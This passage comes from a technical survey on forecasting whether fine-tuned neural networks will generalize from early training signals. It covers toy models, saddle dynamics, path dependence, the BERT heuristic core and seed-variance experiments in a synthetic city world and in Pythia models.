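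The second weight never shrinks, but it stops growing because the first weight has removed the error that was driving both. The effect also depends on the weights starting small. If they started at 0.50 and 0.45, the same ratio as before, the cubed model would end with shares of about 0.63 and 0.37.

### The same loss curve with opposite answers

Suppose a second run starts with the values of w₁ and w₂ swapped. Each weight then follows the path the other took in the first run, so their sum is the same at every moment and the loss curve is identical. But on a diagnostic input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output is w₁ − w₂, which is about 0.999 for the original cubed model and about −0.999 for the swapped one.

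If both starting orders are equally common, no analysis of the training curve can predict the outcome in this example with better than 50 percent accuracy. Sharpness and the local learning coefficient would not help either, because swapping the two numbers leaves the shape of the loss surface unchanged. Rival rules in real tasks are rarely exactly symmetric, so these measurements may help somewhat with prediction there.

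The weights do differ between the two runs. In the cubed model, the output reaches half its target at about time 33. By time 30, a₁ has grown to 0.10 and the first feature's share of the output has risen from 58 to 90 percent, while the loss has fallen only from 0.500 to 0.499. Someone who looked at the weights while the loss was still flat could confidently predict the final strategy.

A direct behavioral test would also work, because w₁ − w₂ is positive from the first step. But the difference is less than a millionth at that point, and in a real network the contributions of the other weights would probably hide it. Reading the weights is also easier here than in a real network, because the observer knows which number belongs to which feature.

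### Noise before the lead has grown

The first feature's initial lead is only 0.001. If a disturbance right after the start adds 0.002 to a₂, the second feature leads 0.011 to 0.010 and ends with more than 99.9 percent. A forecast from the original starting values would be wrong, even if they were measured perfectly.

Suppose the disturbance adds independent random noise to both numbers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, the feature that started ahead stays ahead about 76 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.003, this falls to 59 percent, not much better than guessing. But if the larger noise is added at about time 27, when a₁ has reached 0.05 and a₂ only 0.032, it almost never reverses the order. The loss is still above 0.499 then. The model therefore has a decision point that depends on the size of the noise, as in the branching experiments.

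If the two features are identical in every example, a new data order alone cannot change which one ends up ahead. Each example affects a₁ and a₂ through the same error r, so the difference 1/a₁ − 1/a₂ stays constant however erratically r moves. Changing the outcome requires something that affects the features differently, such as noise in the weights or a few examples in which the features disagree. MNLI has a few such examples, the training pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, and when a run encounters them may matter.

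### Saddles and simplicity bias

Many real networks have loss curves with a flat stretch like the one in this model. A saddle is a point in weight space where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Near a saddle, training is slow and the loss plateaus. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a run passes close to several saddles, and the loss drops sharply between plateaus.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) analyzes a model similar to the toy model. Each effective weight in it is a trained number raised to the power N. The weights all start equal, but each has its own target value, and when N is at least 2, the weights with larger targets converge first. The data therefore determine the order of learning, and a second run from the same small starting value would follow the same order.

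They asked how small the starting values must be for one weight to nearly finish learning before the next has changed much, and found a sharp difference between N = 2 and N = 3. For example, two effective weights might have targets of 1 and 1.1. For the larger to reach 90 percent of its target while the smaller is still below 10 percent of its own, the paper's bounds require both to start below about 10⁻¹⁰ when N = 2. When N = 3, the limit lies somewhere between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. Strongly separated stages are therefore much more plausible in deeper models.

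*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to networks with many interchangeable units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads). In the paper, a solution is simple if a network with few units could express it, and simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple solutions before more complex ones.

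Their explanation starts from the fact that a wide network can imitate a narrow one, for example by keeping some units at zero. When the narrow network reaches the best solution it can express, its gradient is zero, and so is the gradient of the wide network that imitates it. For the wide network, this point is usually a saddle. A run that starts near such a point stays for a while in a region where the network behaves as if it had one unit. The run then leaves along a path where the network behaves as if it had two, and approaches the next saddle.

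Two mechanisms can keep the run close to this path, and they affect forecasting very differently. In two-layer linear networks, where each unit multiplies two trained weights, the data separate the stages. All units first grow along the direction in which input and output are most strongly correlated, so different seeds should learn the same directions in the same order. This leaves little for a forecaster to predict.

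In networks whose units are quadratic in their input weights, the units' starting values separate the stages. Each unit multiplies an output weight by the square of its input weights, so it has three trained factors, like the cubed version of the toy model. Zhang and colleagues call the units' growth "rich-get-richer" and illustrate it with the equation dv/dt = v², under which the difference between two units' values of 1/v stays constant. When the unit that started largest reaches full size, the others are still about as small as they began.

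They tested this distinction by changing the networks and the data. Adding attention heads to a simplified transformer layer shortened its plateaus, because with more random starting values the largest ones lie closer together, whereas adding units to a linear network had little effect. When they made all the relevant correlations in the data equally strong, the linear network lost its intermediate plateaus but the attention layer kept them. If closely spaced starting values also mean smaller leads, less noise would be enough to change which unit grows first in a wider network, though they did not test this.

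Changing which unit grows first does not necessarily change the strategy, since interchangeable units can learn the same thing. In the toy model, by contrast, each number belongs to a fixed feature. The seed could still influence which pattern the network picks up first, because in Zhang and colleagues' derivation, a unit grows mainly along one direction in the data if its output weight starts positive and along another if it starts negative.

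Simplicity bias is also a reason to distrust early behavioral tests. If the simple rule is a shortcut, every run may follow it for a time, including those that later learn a better rule. This fits the early phase that all the question-formation runs shared. In a second, "stationary" kind of simplicity bias, simple solutions are common because they take up more of weight space, whatever path training follows. This kind helps predict base rates but not which run will be the exception.

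The theory is far from covering a fine-tuned language model. Its analysis of training dynamics applies to two-layer networks trained with very small steps, and the starting weights must be near a region where the network behaves like a narrower one. Large random starting weights generally do not meet this condition. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the starting weights had a standard deviation of one millionth. For networks with the common tanh activation, the theory can't predict what happens after the first drop in loss.

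Even in linear networks, nobody has a general method for determining which saddle a run will approach next. A network that can learn ten directions has 252 different solutions that use exactly five of them. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the current saddle is enough to predict the next one or whether the earlier ones matter too. If the earlier ones matter, knowing which plateau a run has reached won't be enough to predict its next saddle, and an observer will need a finer measurement of its weights.

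### Path dependence

AI alignment researchers have discussed this issue as "path dependence." *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, defines it as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of training. Part of the motivation was that a safety check done mid-training is more useful if its result still holds for the finished model.

If path dependence is high, the structures a model learns early differ between runs, survive to the end and shape what it learns later. One proposed reason is that an early feature can remove the gradient a competing feature needs to grow, as happens in the cubed toy model. Another is that some rules need several components that are useless on their own, so training may never produce them all together. If path dependence is low, runs end up alike whatever they learn first. Late changes may wipe out early structures,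 as in grokking, where a small network that has memorized its training data suddenly begins to generalize. There may also be enough low-loss paths between apparently different solutions that training rarely gets stuck in one.

The post does not decide between these pictures, but it does separate how well a half-trained model predicts its own final state from how well one finished run predicts another, which the single term can blur together. Forecasting an individual run is worthwhile only when its half-trained state predicts its final state and other finished runs do not. Other finished runs do predict the outcome for BERT on the passive sentences of HANS, and neither predictor works for the question-formation runs that kept oscillating.

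Readers of the post offered evidence on both sides. One pointed out that induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated sequences, form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes. Another described a network with 500 units per layer, trained on a toy classification task. When a penalty on large weights was applied for about the first 100 steps and then removed, the network learned a different decision boundary than it did with no penalty at all. The difference persisted for at least 5,000 steps.

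The second example shows that an early intervention can have lasting effects, but it doesn't show that ordinary runs differ from one another. The two commenters disagreed about whether to call this path dependence, though both accepted that nearly all random starts could lead to one result while a deliberate nudge leads to another.

Other commenters doubted that path dependence is the same across all of machine learning. One suggested that it is low for the loss and moderate to high for specific behaviors, which is consistent with the repeated runs of BERT. Another expected more path dependence in reinforcement learning, where a model's behavior affects the data it learns from next, so an early tendency can reinforce itself.

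*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a 2023 post, argues that fine-tuning results from the largest language models probably depend on the seed, because smaller models end up with more consistent mechanisms after fine-tuning when their pretraining is close to convergence, and the largest models are still far from it. Later experiments by Kwok and colleagues weaken this argument, since their BERT runs separated most when they started from the checkpoint with the most pretraining.

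### A core that good and bad solutions share

In the toy model, the two strategies use separate weights that compete to remove the same error. If real networks worked this way, a partly trained model would contain a separate part for each strategy, and an observer could compare their sizes. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) tested a version of this idea on BERT and found a different structure.

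Researchers fine-tuned one BERT model on MNLI and another on QQP, then searched each for subnetworks, smaller sets of components that could replace the full model. A pruning algorithm removed attention heads by replacing their outputs with their averages over the training data, while trying to keep the model's predictions unchanged. They repeated the search with 12 seeds at each of several subnetwork sizes. The seeds affected only the pruning because the fine-tuned model stayed the same.

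When Bhaskar and colleagues removed half of the model's components, the resulting subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on ordinary MNLI pairs but varied widely on out-of-distribution items. On the HANS constituent items that begin with an "if" clause, accuracy ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 percent. The subnetwork that scored 50.2 percent on those items scored only 19.5 percent on items with swapped subject and object, while another scored 18.0 percent on the "if" items and 41.4 percent on the swapped ones. With 70 percent of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74 to 76 percent on MNLI but failed almost completely on HANS.

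These subnetworks could have been separate solutions inside one model. The competing-subnetworks explanation, which researchers have used for grokking in small networks, predicts that subnetworks for different rules should have few components in common. It also predicts that the model's effective size should fall when it begins to generalize, because a compact solution replaces a larger one. Effective size here is the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy stays within 3 points of the full model's.

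Neither prediction held. Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in every MNLI subnetwork at both levels of pruning. Twelve random subnetworks with 70 percent of the heads removed would share, on average, less than a thousandth of one head. The same nine heads were also in the subnetworks of a checkpoint saved just before the model began to generalize. When OOD accuracy rose, the effective size needed to match it rose steeply, but the size needed for ordinary MNLI pairs stayed about the same.

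Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them connect words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis, which is the information the word-overlap shortcut needs. But the better solution also needs these heads. The full model got 86.7 percent of the swapped items right. Removing a single core head cut this to 45.4 percent, and removing three cut it to 3.6 percent, although accuracy on MNLI fell by only 3 points. Removing a head outside the core lowered accuracy on the swapped items by half a point on average.

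The model therefore seems to have kept its shortcut and learned additional heads that use the shortcut's output to reach better answers. This resembles the growth in active units in saddle-to-saddle dynamics, though that theory doesn't cover BERT, which starts from pretrained weights. The results for QQP were similar, and five of the eight heads in its core were also in the MNLI core. Bhaskar and colleagues think that pretrained BERT may already have contained these overlap detectors. They found much the same pattern in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more may generalize differently.

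This evidence counts against separate, competing sets of attention heads. It does not rule out competition on a finer scale, because two rules can use the same head in different ways. It also does not show how runs with different training seeds diverge, since all the MNLI subnetworks came from a single run. Most runs may begin with nearly the same core and differ in the heads they add later.

If so, forecasting is harder than in the toy model. The part of the network that is easiest to detect early would be the same in runs that later generalize and runs that don't. The heads that later distinguish these runs might still be doing something else, or might differ too little to measure. Effective size would not help predict the outcome early either, because it rose together with OOD accuracy and measuring it requires the diagnostic set.

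Parts that develop late are also exposed to noise for longer. Suppose that the two numbers in the toy model cannot start growing until a shared core has formed, and that each training step before then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to the gap between them. If the core takes 100 steps to form, the accumulated noise is as large as the initial lead of 0.001, and a forecast from the starting values is right about 84 percent of the time. If it takes 2,500 steps, the noise is five times the lead, and the forecast is right about 58 percent of the time. An observer would predict the outcome better by measuring after the core has formed, as the later parts begin to grow.

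## Forecasting fine-tuning results from pretrained checkpoints

The end of pretraining is a convenient time to make a forecast because most of the training is over. However, the model has not yet been trained on its fine-tuning task, and some differences between seeds may appear only once fine-tuning begins. Yang and Park measured many properties of pretrained models and compared them with how well the same models generalized after fine-tuning.

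Earlier work gave Yang and Park reason to look beyond the pretraining loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that language models with almost the same loss can perform differently on downstream tasks, for example when one trained longer after its loss leveled off. Yang and Park instead kept training length fixed and varied only the seed.

### The city world

The setting comes from *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026). It contains 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones in the Atlantic, all on a flat map. Each city's name is a random number that gives no hint of its location. The model trains on statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. The data never includes the cities' coordinates, so the model can learn their positions only from many such relations. The seven kinds of statement cover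 distances, angles, areas, perimeters, compass directions, whether a city lies inside a shape formed by others, and whether two lines cross.

Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on this material for 656,000 steps each. The seed set the initial weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned every model for about 33,000 steps on the new task of giving the signed angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

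The four cities in each fine-tuning example are either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The OOD test mixes the two groups, as in the angle between Lima–Toronto and Cairo–Delhi. The pretraining statements mixed the groups freely, so every model had the data it needed to place all the cities on one map.

Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.06, because the 20-degree window covers one eighteenth of a circle. Always answering with the most common angle gives 0.10. Yang and Park also pretrained models on statements that never related the two groups, and none of the 30 fine-tuning runs from these models scored above 0.20. They therefore counted a run as generalizing across the groups only if it scored above 0.205.

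The 278 runs had final pretraining losses within 5 percent of one another, but their OOD accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of these runs, 216 scored 0.205 or lower, 47 scored between 0.205 and 0.30, and 15, the "good" runs a forecaster would want to find, scored 0.30 or higher.

The scores measure how well a run generalizes, not which of two named rules it follows. A run that scores 0.07 may apply a wrong rule consistently or answer almost at random, and two runs that score 0.25 may fail on different questions. But in the question-formation task, a score of 0 shows that the run follows the linear rule.

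Each score is also the highest the run reached at any evaluation during fine-tuning, and some runs later fell well below it. One run with a peak of at least 0.40 ended between 0.10 and 0.23. Using final scores could therefore change which runs count as good.

### Predictors measured before fine-tuning

Every pretrained model performed at chance on the new task, so a direct behavioral test did not help, and Yang and Park had to look for other signs.

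They computed several geometric summaries of the model's internal states for the cities, taken after the fifth of its six layers. Some describe how many dimensions the states spread over, and another gives the distance between the centers of the two groups of cities. The most promising in principle was cross-group decodability. They fitted a linear function from internal states to coordinates on one group and checked how well it located the cities in the other. A model that keeps all cities on one map, as the OOD test seems to require, should do well on this measure.

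They also tried a linear readout of the answer. They gave each pretrained model 2,500 questions from the new task without changing its weights, and recorded its internal state at the equals sign, where the answer would begin. They then fitted a linear regression from these states to the correct angle, using 80 percent of the within-group questions. The readout score is the correlation between the predicted and true angles on the remaining within-group questions, so computing it requires no cross-group questions.

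The table compares these measures. For each one, a forecaster selects the 10% of runs that look best. Precision is the share of selected runs that are good, and recall is the share of the 15 good runs that the forecaster selects.

| Measure | Correlation with OOD accuracy | Good runs selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0 | 1.5 of 27 on average | 5.4% | 10% |
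| Final pretraining loss | −0.41 | 2 of 27 | 7% | 13% |
| Geometric summaries | at most 0.16 in size | 2 or 3 | 8–12% | 13–20% |
| Linear readout of the answer | 0.32 | 7 of 27 | 26% | 47% |

The readout found nearly five times as many good runs as random selection would, although it correlates less strongly with OOD accuracy than the loss does. Most of the 278 runs never generalized across the groups, so the correlation partly reflects small differences between poor runs, which do not matter to someone looking for the best ones.

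Overall accuracy would hide this advantage. Labeling the readout's 27 selected runs good and the rest poor is correct for 250 of 278 runs (90 percent), while labeling every run poor is correct for 94.6 percent.

With only 15 good runs, it is uncertain which screen is better. The readout's precision is 19 percentage points higher than the loss's, but Yang and Park's 95 percent bootstrap interval for this difference, obtained by repeatedly resampling the runs, is −4 to 41 points, so the two screens could be equally good. The evidence that the readout beats random selection is stronger. Only about one in 2,000 random selections would include seven or more good runs, and the result remains convincing after allowing for the ten or so other measures Yang and Park tried.

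The comparison is also a reasonably fair test of forecasting, because the regression behind the readout is fitted to the correct angles, not to the runs' outcomes. But more than half of the good runs were outside the readout's top tenth, and 20 of the 27 runs it selected were not good. Yang and Park report finding no single function of the pretrained representation that predicts how well a run will fine-tune.

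### How much there is to predict

Part of the outcome depends on the fine-tuning itself, so even predictions based on a perfect measurement of the pretrained model would sometimes be wrong. To measure how large this part is, Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models with ten seeds each. The pretraining seed explained 73.6 percent of the variance in OOD accuracy. In an earlier set of seven models, each fine-tuned 14 times, the pretraining seed explained 89.9 percent, but they had picked those seven to cover the whole range of scores, which makes differences between models look larger.

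This amounts to a branching experiment at the last step of pretraining. If the pretrained model accounts for 73.6 percent of the variance, the best possible measurement of that model would correlate with the result of a single fine-tuning run at about 0.86, the square root of 0.736. The readout's correlation is only 0.32, so it misses most of the pretraining seed's effect.

The fine-tuning seed affected the result more for some pretrained models than for others. Two of the seven models scored below 0.10 with every seed, and the two best never fell below 0.31. The scores of the three in between varied much more. One of them ranged from 0.09 to 0.31, so the order of the fine-tuning data alone could determine whether it generalized across the groups.

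Yang and Park tested whether good seeds can be identified before pretraining starts. They took ten seeds, combined the initial weights of each with the data order of every other, and pretrained all 90 new combinations in full. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (r = −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (r = 0.02). The best seed had originally scored about 0.41, but its initial weights averaged 0.15 with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other initial weights.

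Ten seeds are too few to show that these correlations are zero. An observed value of −0.12 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.55. Still, only two of the 90 combinations reached 0.30, so reusing half of a good seed was not a reliable way to get another good run.

An older fine-tuning experiment gave a different result. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, paired each set of initial weights with each data order in 2,100 fine-tuning runs of BERT on four tasks. Some initial weights were consistently better than others, and one set ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. Only the weights of the small classifier on top of BERT varied at the start, 2,048 out of 340 million, and the rest came from the same pretrained model. In the city world, the whole network starts with random weights, and which parts become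 useful may depend on the first examples in training.

### When the ranking of the seeds appears

Yang and Park tested all 278 models on the pretraining tasks at 42 checkpoints, and the scores did not separate the runs that would later generalize from the rest at any checkpoint.

Fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint was much more informative. For 266 of the seeds, Yang and Park found the checkpoint at which the loss on held-out text first reached 0.960 ± 0.005, and fine-tuned from there for half the usual time. Although the models had nearly the same loss, their OOD accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. These scores correlated at 0.84 with the scores that the same seeds reached after full pretraining.

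The correlation of 0.84 is about as high as the noise in fine-tuning allows. In the random sample of 43 models, scores from two fine-tuning runs that start from the same checkpoint with different seeds would correlate at about 0.74. The 0.84 can be higher because Yang and Park normally used one fixed fine-tuning seed, and because the full set of models includes more extreme scores. Pretraining after the matched checkpoint therefore seems to have changed the ranking very little.

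Some matched checkpoints came about a third of the way through pretraining, at 230,000 steps, but others came at the very end because those runs took that long to reach the required loss. For the slowest runs, the two scores being compared come from nearly the same model, which raises the correlation. The result also does not establish a decision point, because nobody gave the runs a new data order after the matched checkpoint.

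The representations may settle even earlier. When Park trained a model on the angle task alone, its internal map of the cities was essentially fixed after the first 15 percent of training, while the loss kept falling for much longer. In Yang and Park's pictures of the internal maps at ten checkpoints, clear differences between seeds appear early in pretraining and persist. But no summary of the finished maps predicted the outcome well, so these differences are not enough to tell which maps are good.

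Trial fine-tuning from an intermediate checkpoint does not require interpreting the map. The trial is also short in this setting, since half the usual fine-tuning takes about 16,500 steps and pretraining takes 656,000. If a run reached the matched loss at step 230,000 and the trial went badly, stopping there would save about 60 percent of the total steps for full pretraining and fine-tuning. Judging the trial still requires the OOD test, and a correlation over all runs does not show how many of the 15 good runs such a trial would have identified.

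Screening with the readout at the end of pretraining saves far less. Fine-tuning only the 27 selected models instead of all 278 would reduce total training steps by about 4 percent and lose 8 of the 15 good runs. A developer with the budget to pretrain many models would do better to fine-tune all of them.

### Signals from fine-tuning itself

A developer without an OOD test has to rely on how a model handles the within-group questions. By the end of ordinary fine-tuning, ID accuracy is a poor guide to OOD accuracy. The correlation between the two is 0.51, and half of the runs have an ID accuracy of about 0.89 or more.

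ID scores are more spread out earlier in fine-tuning. According to Yang and Park, the ranking of seeds by ID accuracy after the first 4 percent of fine-tuning, or about 1,300 steps, roughly matches their ranking by later generalization. Models that generalize learn the within-group questions sooner, but models with less suitable representations eventually fit them too, so the final ID score no longer reflects the difference in speed.

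Yang and Park argue that fine-tuning can force the model to fit the data by reshaping the representation. Across runs, the total change in the weights during fine-tuning correlated at −0.40 with OOD accuracy, so models that changed less tended to generalize better. Good and poor runs differed in how much the layers that build the representation of the cities changed, while the last layer changed by similar amounts in both.

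To prevent this reshaping, they added a penalty for moving the model's fifth-layer states away from their recent values. They reset the reference point at regular intervals, so the representation could still change, but only slowly. Under this regularized fine-tuning, many models could no longer fit the within-group questions. ID accuracy now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with OOD accuracy rose to 0.67. The linear readout's correlation with OOD accuracy rose to 0.64, twice its value under ordinary fine-tuning.

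Yang and Park report that ID accuracy under regularized fine-tuning separates the seeds that generalize from those that don't with an AUC of 0.95. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen run that generalizes scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Even a high AUC can leave many false alarms when the outcome is rare. Suppose the scores of generalizing runs and of other runs follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.95, a cutoff can then catch 88 percent of the generalizing runs while wrongly selecting 12 percent of the others. If the 62 runs above 0.205 count as generalizing, this gives about 54 correct selections and 26 false alarms, a precision of 67 percent. If only the 15 good runs count and the AUC is the same, it gives about 13 correct selections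 and 32 false alarms, a precision of 29 percent.

Yang and Park propose a cutoff of 0.70 ID accuracy, but they do not describe testing it on runs that weren't used to choose it. The AUC of 0.95 is unaffected because it does not depend on the cutoff, but the rule's precision and recall on new seeds are unknown. The rule could be used when no OOD test exists, but it requires a full regularized fine-tuning run, so it gives no earlier warning than ordinary fine-tuning does.

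### Moving a representation from one run to another

All of these correlations could arise if some other property of the seed affected both the representation and the fine-tuning result. Yang and Park therefore changed the representations directly.

In the first experiment, they gave the models the correct map by adding a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to the model's internal state for that city. They did this at every layer after the first, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Average OOD accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that every city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17 even though the models still fitted the within-group questions. A correct map is therefore enough for the task. These models used a slightly different setup, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the 278 runs.

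In the second experiment they transferred a learned map. Representation distillation trains one model, the recipient, to reproduce the internal states of another, the teacher. For an input x, the added loss is

L = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the state after the fifth layer and θ stands for the recipient's weights. Yang and Park first continued the recipient's pretraining with this loss added, using ordinary pretraining text, and then fine-tuned it with the loss still in place.

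They took one of the three best runs as the teacher and two poor runs as recipients. After ordinary fine-tuning, the recipients scored 0.10 and 0.08. With representation distillation they scored 0.28 and 0.27. They also tried extra pretraining of the same length without the teacher on one recipient, and it had almost no effect.

For comparison, they trained the same recipients to match the teacher's next-token predictions instead of its internal states. The recipients' predictions became more like the teacher's, but their OOD accuracy after fine-tuning stayed at 0.07. Even before this training, the teacher and the recipients had agreed on 81 percent of next tokens in pretraining text. Comparing pretrained models by their outputs on such text would therefore probably miss differences in what they can learn from fine-tuning.

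The transfer was only partial, as the recipients stayed below the 0.30 that defines a good run. The gain also largely depended on keeping the teacher's states as a target during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park fine-tuned without this target, one recipient rose to 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. The installed map apparently does not persist through ordinary fine-tuning, at least not in a usable form.

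They then used 274 of the runs as teachers for the same poor recipient. The recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's own score under regularized fine-tuning, but it did not follow the teacher's score under ordinary fine-tuning. In a shorter version with 29 teachers and three recipients, the correlation with the ordinary score was −0.21. Yang and Park say this is because the ordinary score also depends on how much fine-tuning damages the representation. A measure of the pretrained map could therefore capture quite accurately what the map makes possible and still be a mediocre forecast of the results of ordinary fine-tuning.

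A model's map can be hard to repair if its pretraining text never related the Americas to the rest of the world. Yang and Park trained some such models further on statements that did relate the two groups, but none of 25 subsequent fine-tuning runs generalized across the groups. Representation distillation from a teacher with a joint map raised one such model from 0.08 to 0.32. For these models, the outcome could be predicted from the pretraining data without measuring the individual run.

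Together, the experiments are good evidence that the representation affects generalization rather than merely correlating with it. They do not identify which property of the representation is responsible, which is why the forecasts are weaker than the evidence for causation.

### The Pythia models

Yang and Park repeated the distillation with Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using van der Wal and colleagues' ten pretraining seeds for each model. They fine-tuned the models on facts about 400 invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. For 240 of the people, the training text also included the two-step question of which country the person lives in. The OOD test consisted of that question for the other 160 people.

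After ordinary fine-tuning, the ten smaller models scored between 0.21 and 0.32 and the ten larger ones between 0.30 and 0.54, compared with 0.05 for guessing. Distillation from a strong seed at the tenth of 12 layers raised the worst of the smaller models from 0.22 to 0.40. As a control, Yang and Park used the model's own earlier states as the target instead of the teacher's, and the same model reached only 0.26. In the larger model, distillation near the top of the network clearly beat this control in 22 of 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, layer and strength.

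They arrived at those layers and strengths after a first attempt in the larger model failed. That attempt applied distillation at the eighth and twelfth of the model's 24 layers, with a stronger pull toward the teacher, and never did better than the control. The later result rests on several seeds per setting, so it is unlikely to be luck, but anyone applying the method to another model would have to search for suitable settings again.

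One of the two teachers for the larger model scored 0.48 under regularized fine-tuning, the best of all ten seeds, but only 0.30 under ordinary fine-tuning, at the bottom of the range. As in the city world, a good representation did not guarantee a good result under ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park did not try to forecast the ten Pythia results from the pretrained checkpoints, so all the evidence on prediction comes from the synthetic world. They also say it is unknown whether the same lottery occurs in much larger pretraining runs.

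### Predictors in larger language models

Other researchers have forecast fine-tuning results for larger models, though the models or tasks they compared differed in more than the seed. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by changing the training objective, data mixture and data filtering. They then tried to predict which of two variants would do better after fine-tuning.

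Choosing variants by perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, gave the wrong answer more than 60 percent of the time. In the city world, lower pretraining loss was associated with slightly better generalization, but here the variants that predicted ordinary text best tended to do worse. The direction of the relationship evidently depends on what differs between the models, so a forecaster cannot assume it will be the same in another comparison.

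Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier on five measures, including how well each variant did with a few examples in the prompt. They fitted it on 60 percent of the variants and tested it on pairs from the remaining 40 percent, a check that the 0.70 cutoff lacks. The classifier was correct for about 75 percent of pairs overall, about 90 percent of those that differed most, and close to 50 percent of those that differed least. Some of its success may come from recognizing training recipes that generally do well, which would not help with runs that share one recipe.

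A linear probe can predict much better than it did in the city world if the comparison is between facts instead of seeds. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught models arbitrary new labels for things they already knew. For instance, they taught a model that Paris belongs with "crab", the label for all places in Europe, and tested whether it would give Munich the same label. They did this for 70 kinds of fact in each of 11 language models. The better a linear probe could read the original fact from the pretrained model, the better the new label generalized, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model.

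These correlations remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model could recall the fact, how often its subjects occurred in pretraining text, and the number of answers and training examples. The differences in how a model stores different kinds of fact are probably far larger than the differences between two seeds on the same task, and larger differences are easier to predict. A developer can use the method to predict which facts a given model will build on successfully, but it has not been used to choose between seeds.

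When a pretrained model already has some success at a task, a behavioral test may be enough to forecast the result of fine-tuning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to checkpoints from early in pretraining. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterward. No comparable measurement was possible for the city models, because they all started the new task at chance level.

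Trial runs also help predict training results in language models. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) predicts which individual problems a model will get better at when developers train it further after pretraining. On one base model, the gains in a new run correlated at 0.37 with the gains in an existing run of a different type, and at 0.28 with the best signal from the base model alone. On a second base model, the figures were 0.28 and 0.16. The existing run has to start from the same base model, so a developer with a newly pretrained model would first have to do one trial run.

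## Forecasts from training curves and in-distribution measurements

Even a short trial run takes extra compute, and a set of reference runs takes much more. Recording a run's loss curve, the size of its weights and its internal responses to ordinary inputs takes almost no extra compute, and researchers have related all three to later results. Applying such a measurement to a new run may not require a diagnostic set, but someone must first work out from finished runs which values go with which results.

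### Loss curves and extrapolated weights

In the two-feature model described earlier, runs with opposite strategies have identical loss curves. The city world comes close to this. Yang and Park plotted the loss curves of 47 runs over the first 5,000 pretraining steps, when the loss changes fastest. The curves did not separate the runs that later generalized well from the others.

Learning speed over a longer period was slightly informative. Across the 266 runs that Yang and Park fine-tuned from a matched loss, the number of steps a run took to reach that loss correlated at −0.38 with its OOD accuracy. Faster runs did somewhat better, but speed accounts for only about 14 percent of the variance. The measurement also comes late, because even the fastest run did not reach that loss until about a third of the way through pretraining.

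*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) gives little reason to expect that a forecaster could instead extrapolate a run's weights and test the predicted model. Wang, Tang and Qi measured how well recent updates predict the movement of the weights over the next five checkpoints, in image classifiers and Pythia models. Biases and normalization parameters moved more predictably than the large weight matrices, whose movement as a whole was largely unpredictable even over that short period.

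### A hidden Markov model of training

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, looked for broader stages in how the weights change during training. They trained each network with 40 seeds and summarized every checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as the mean and variance of the weights and their L2 norm, a measure of their overall size. They rescaled each statistic within each run to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequences.

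A hidden Markov model assumes that a process is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. From one checkpoint to the next, a run either stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state has its own typical measurements. If s_t is the state at checkpoint t and z_t is the list of rescaled statistics, the model has two parts:

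p(s_t | s_{t−1}) and p(z_t | s_t = k) = N(μ_k, Σ_k)

The left-hand part gives the probability of each move between states. The right-hand part treats the statistics in state k as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k. A fitting algorithm adjusts both parts to maximize the probability of the recorded sequences, and the fitted model assigns a state to every checkpoint. Hu and colleagues held out a fifth of the runs to choose the number of states. They drew the result as a map, with arrows for the moves that occurred in at least one run.

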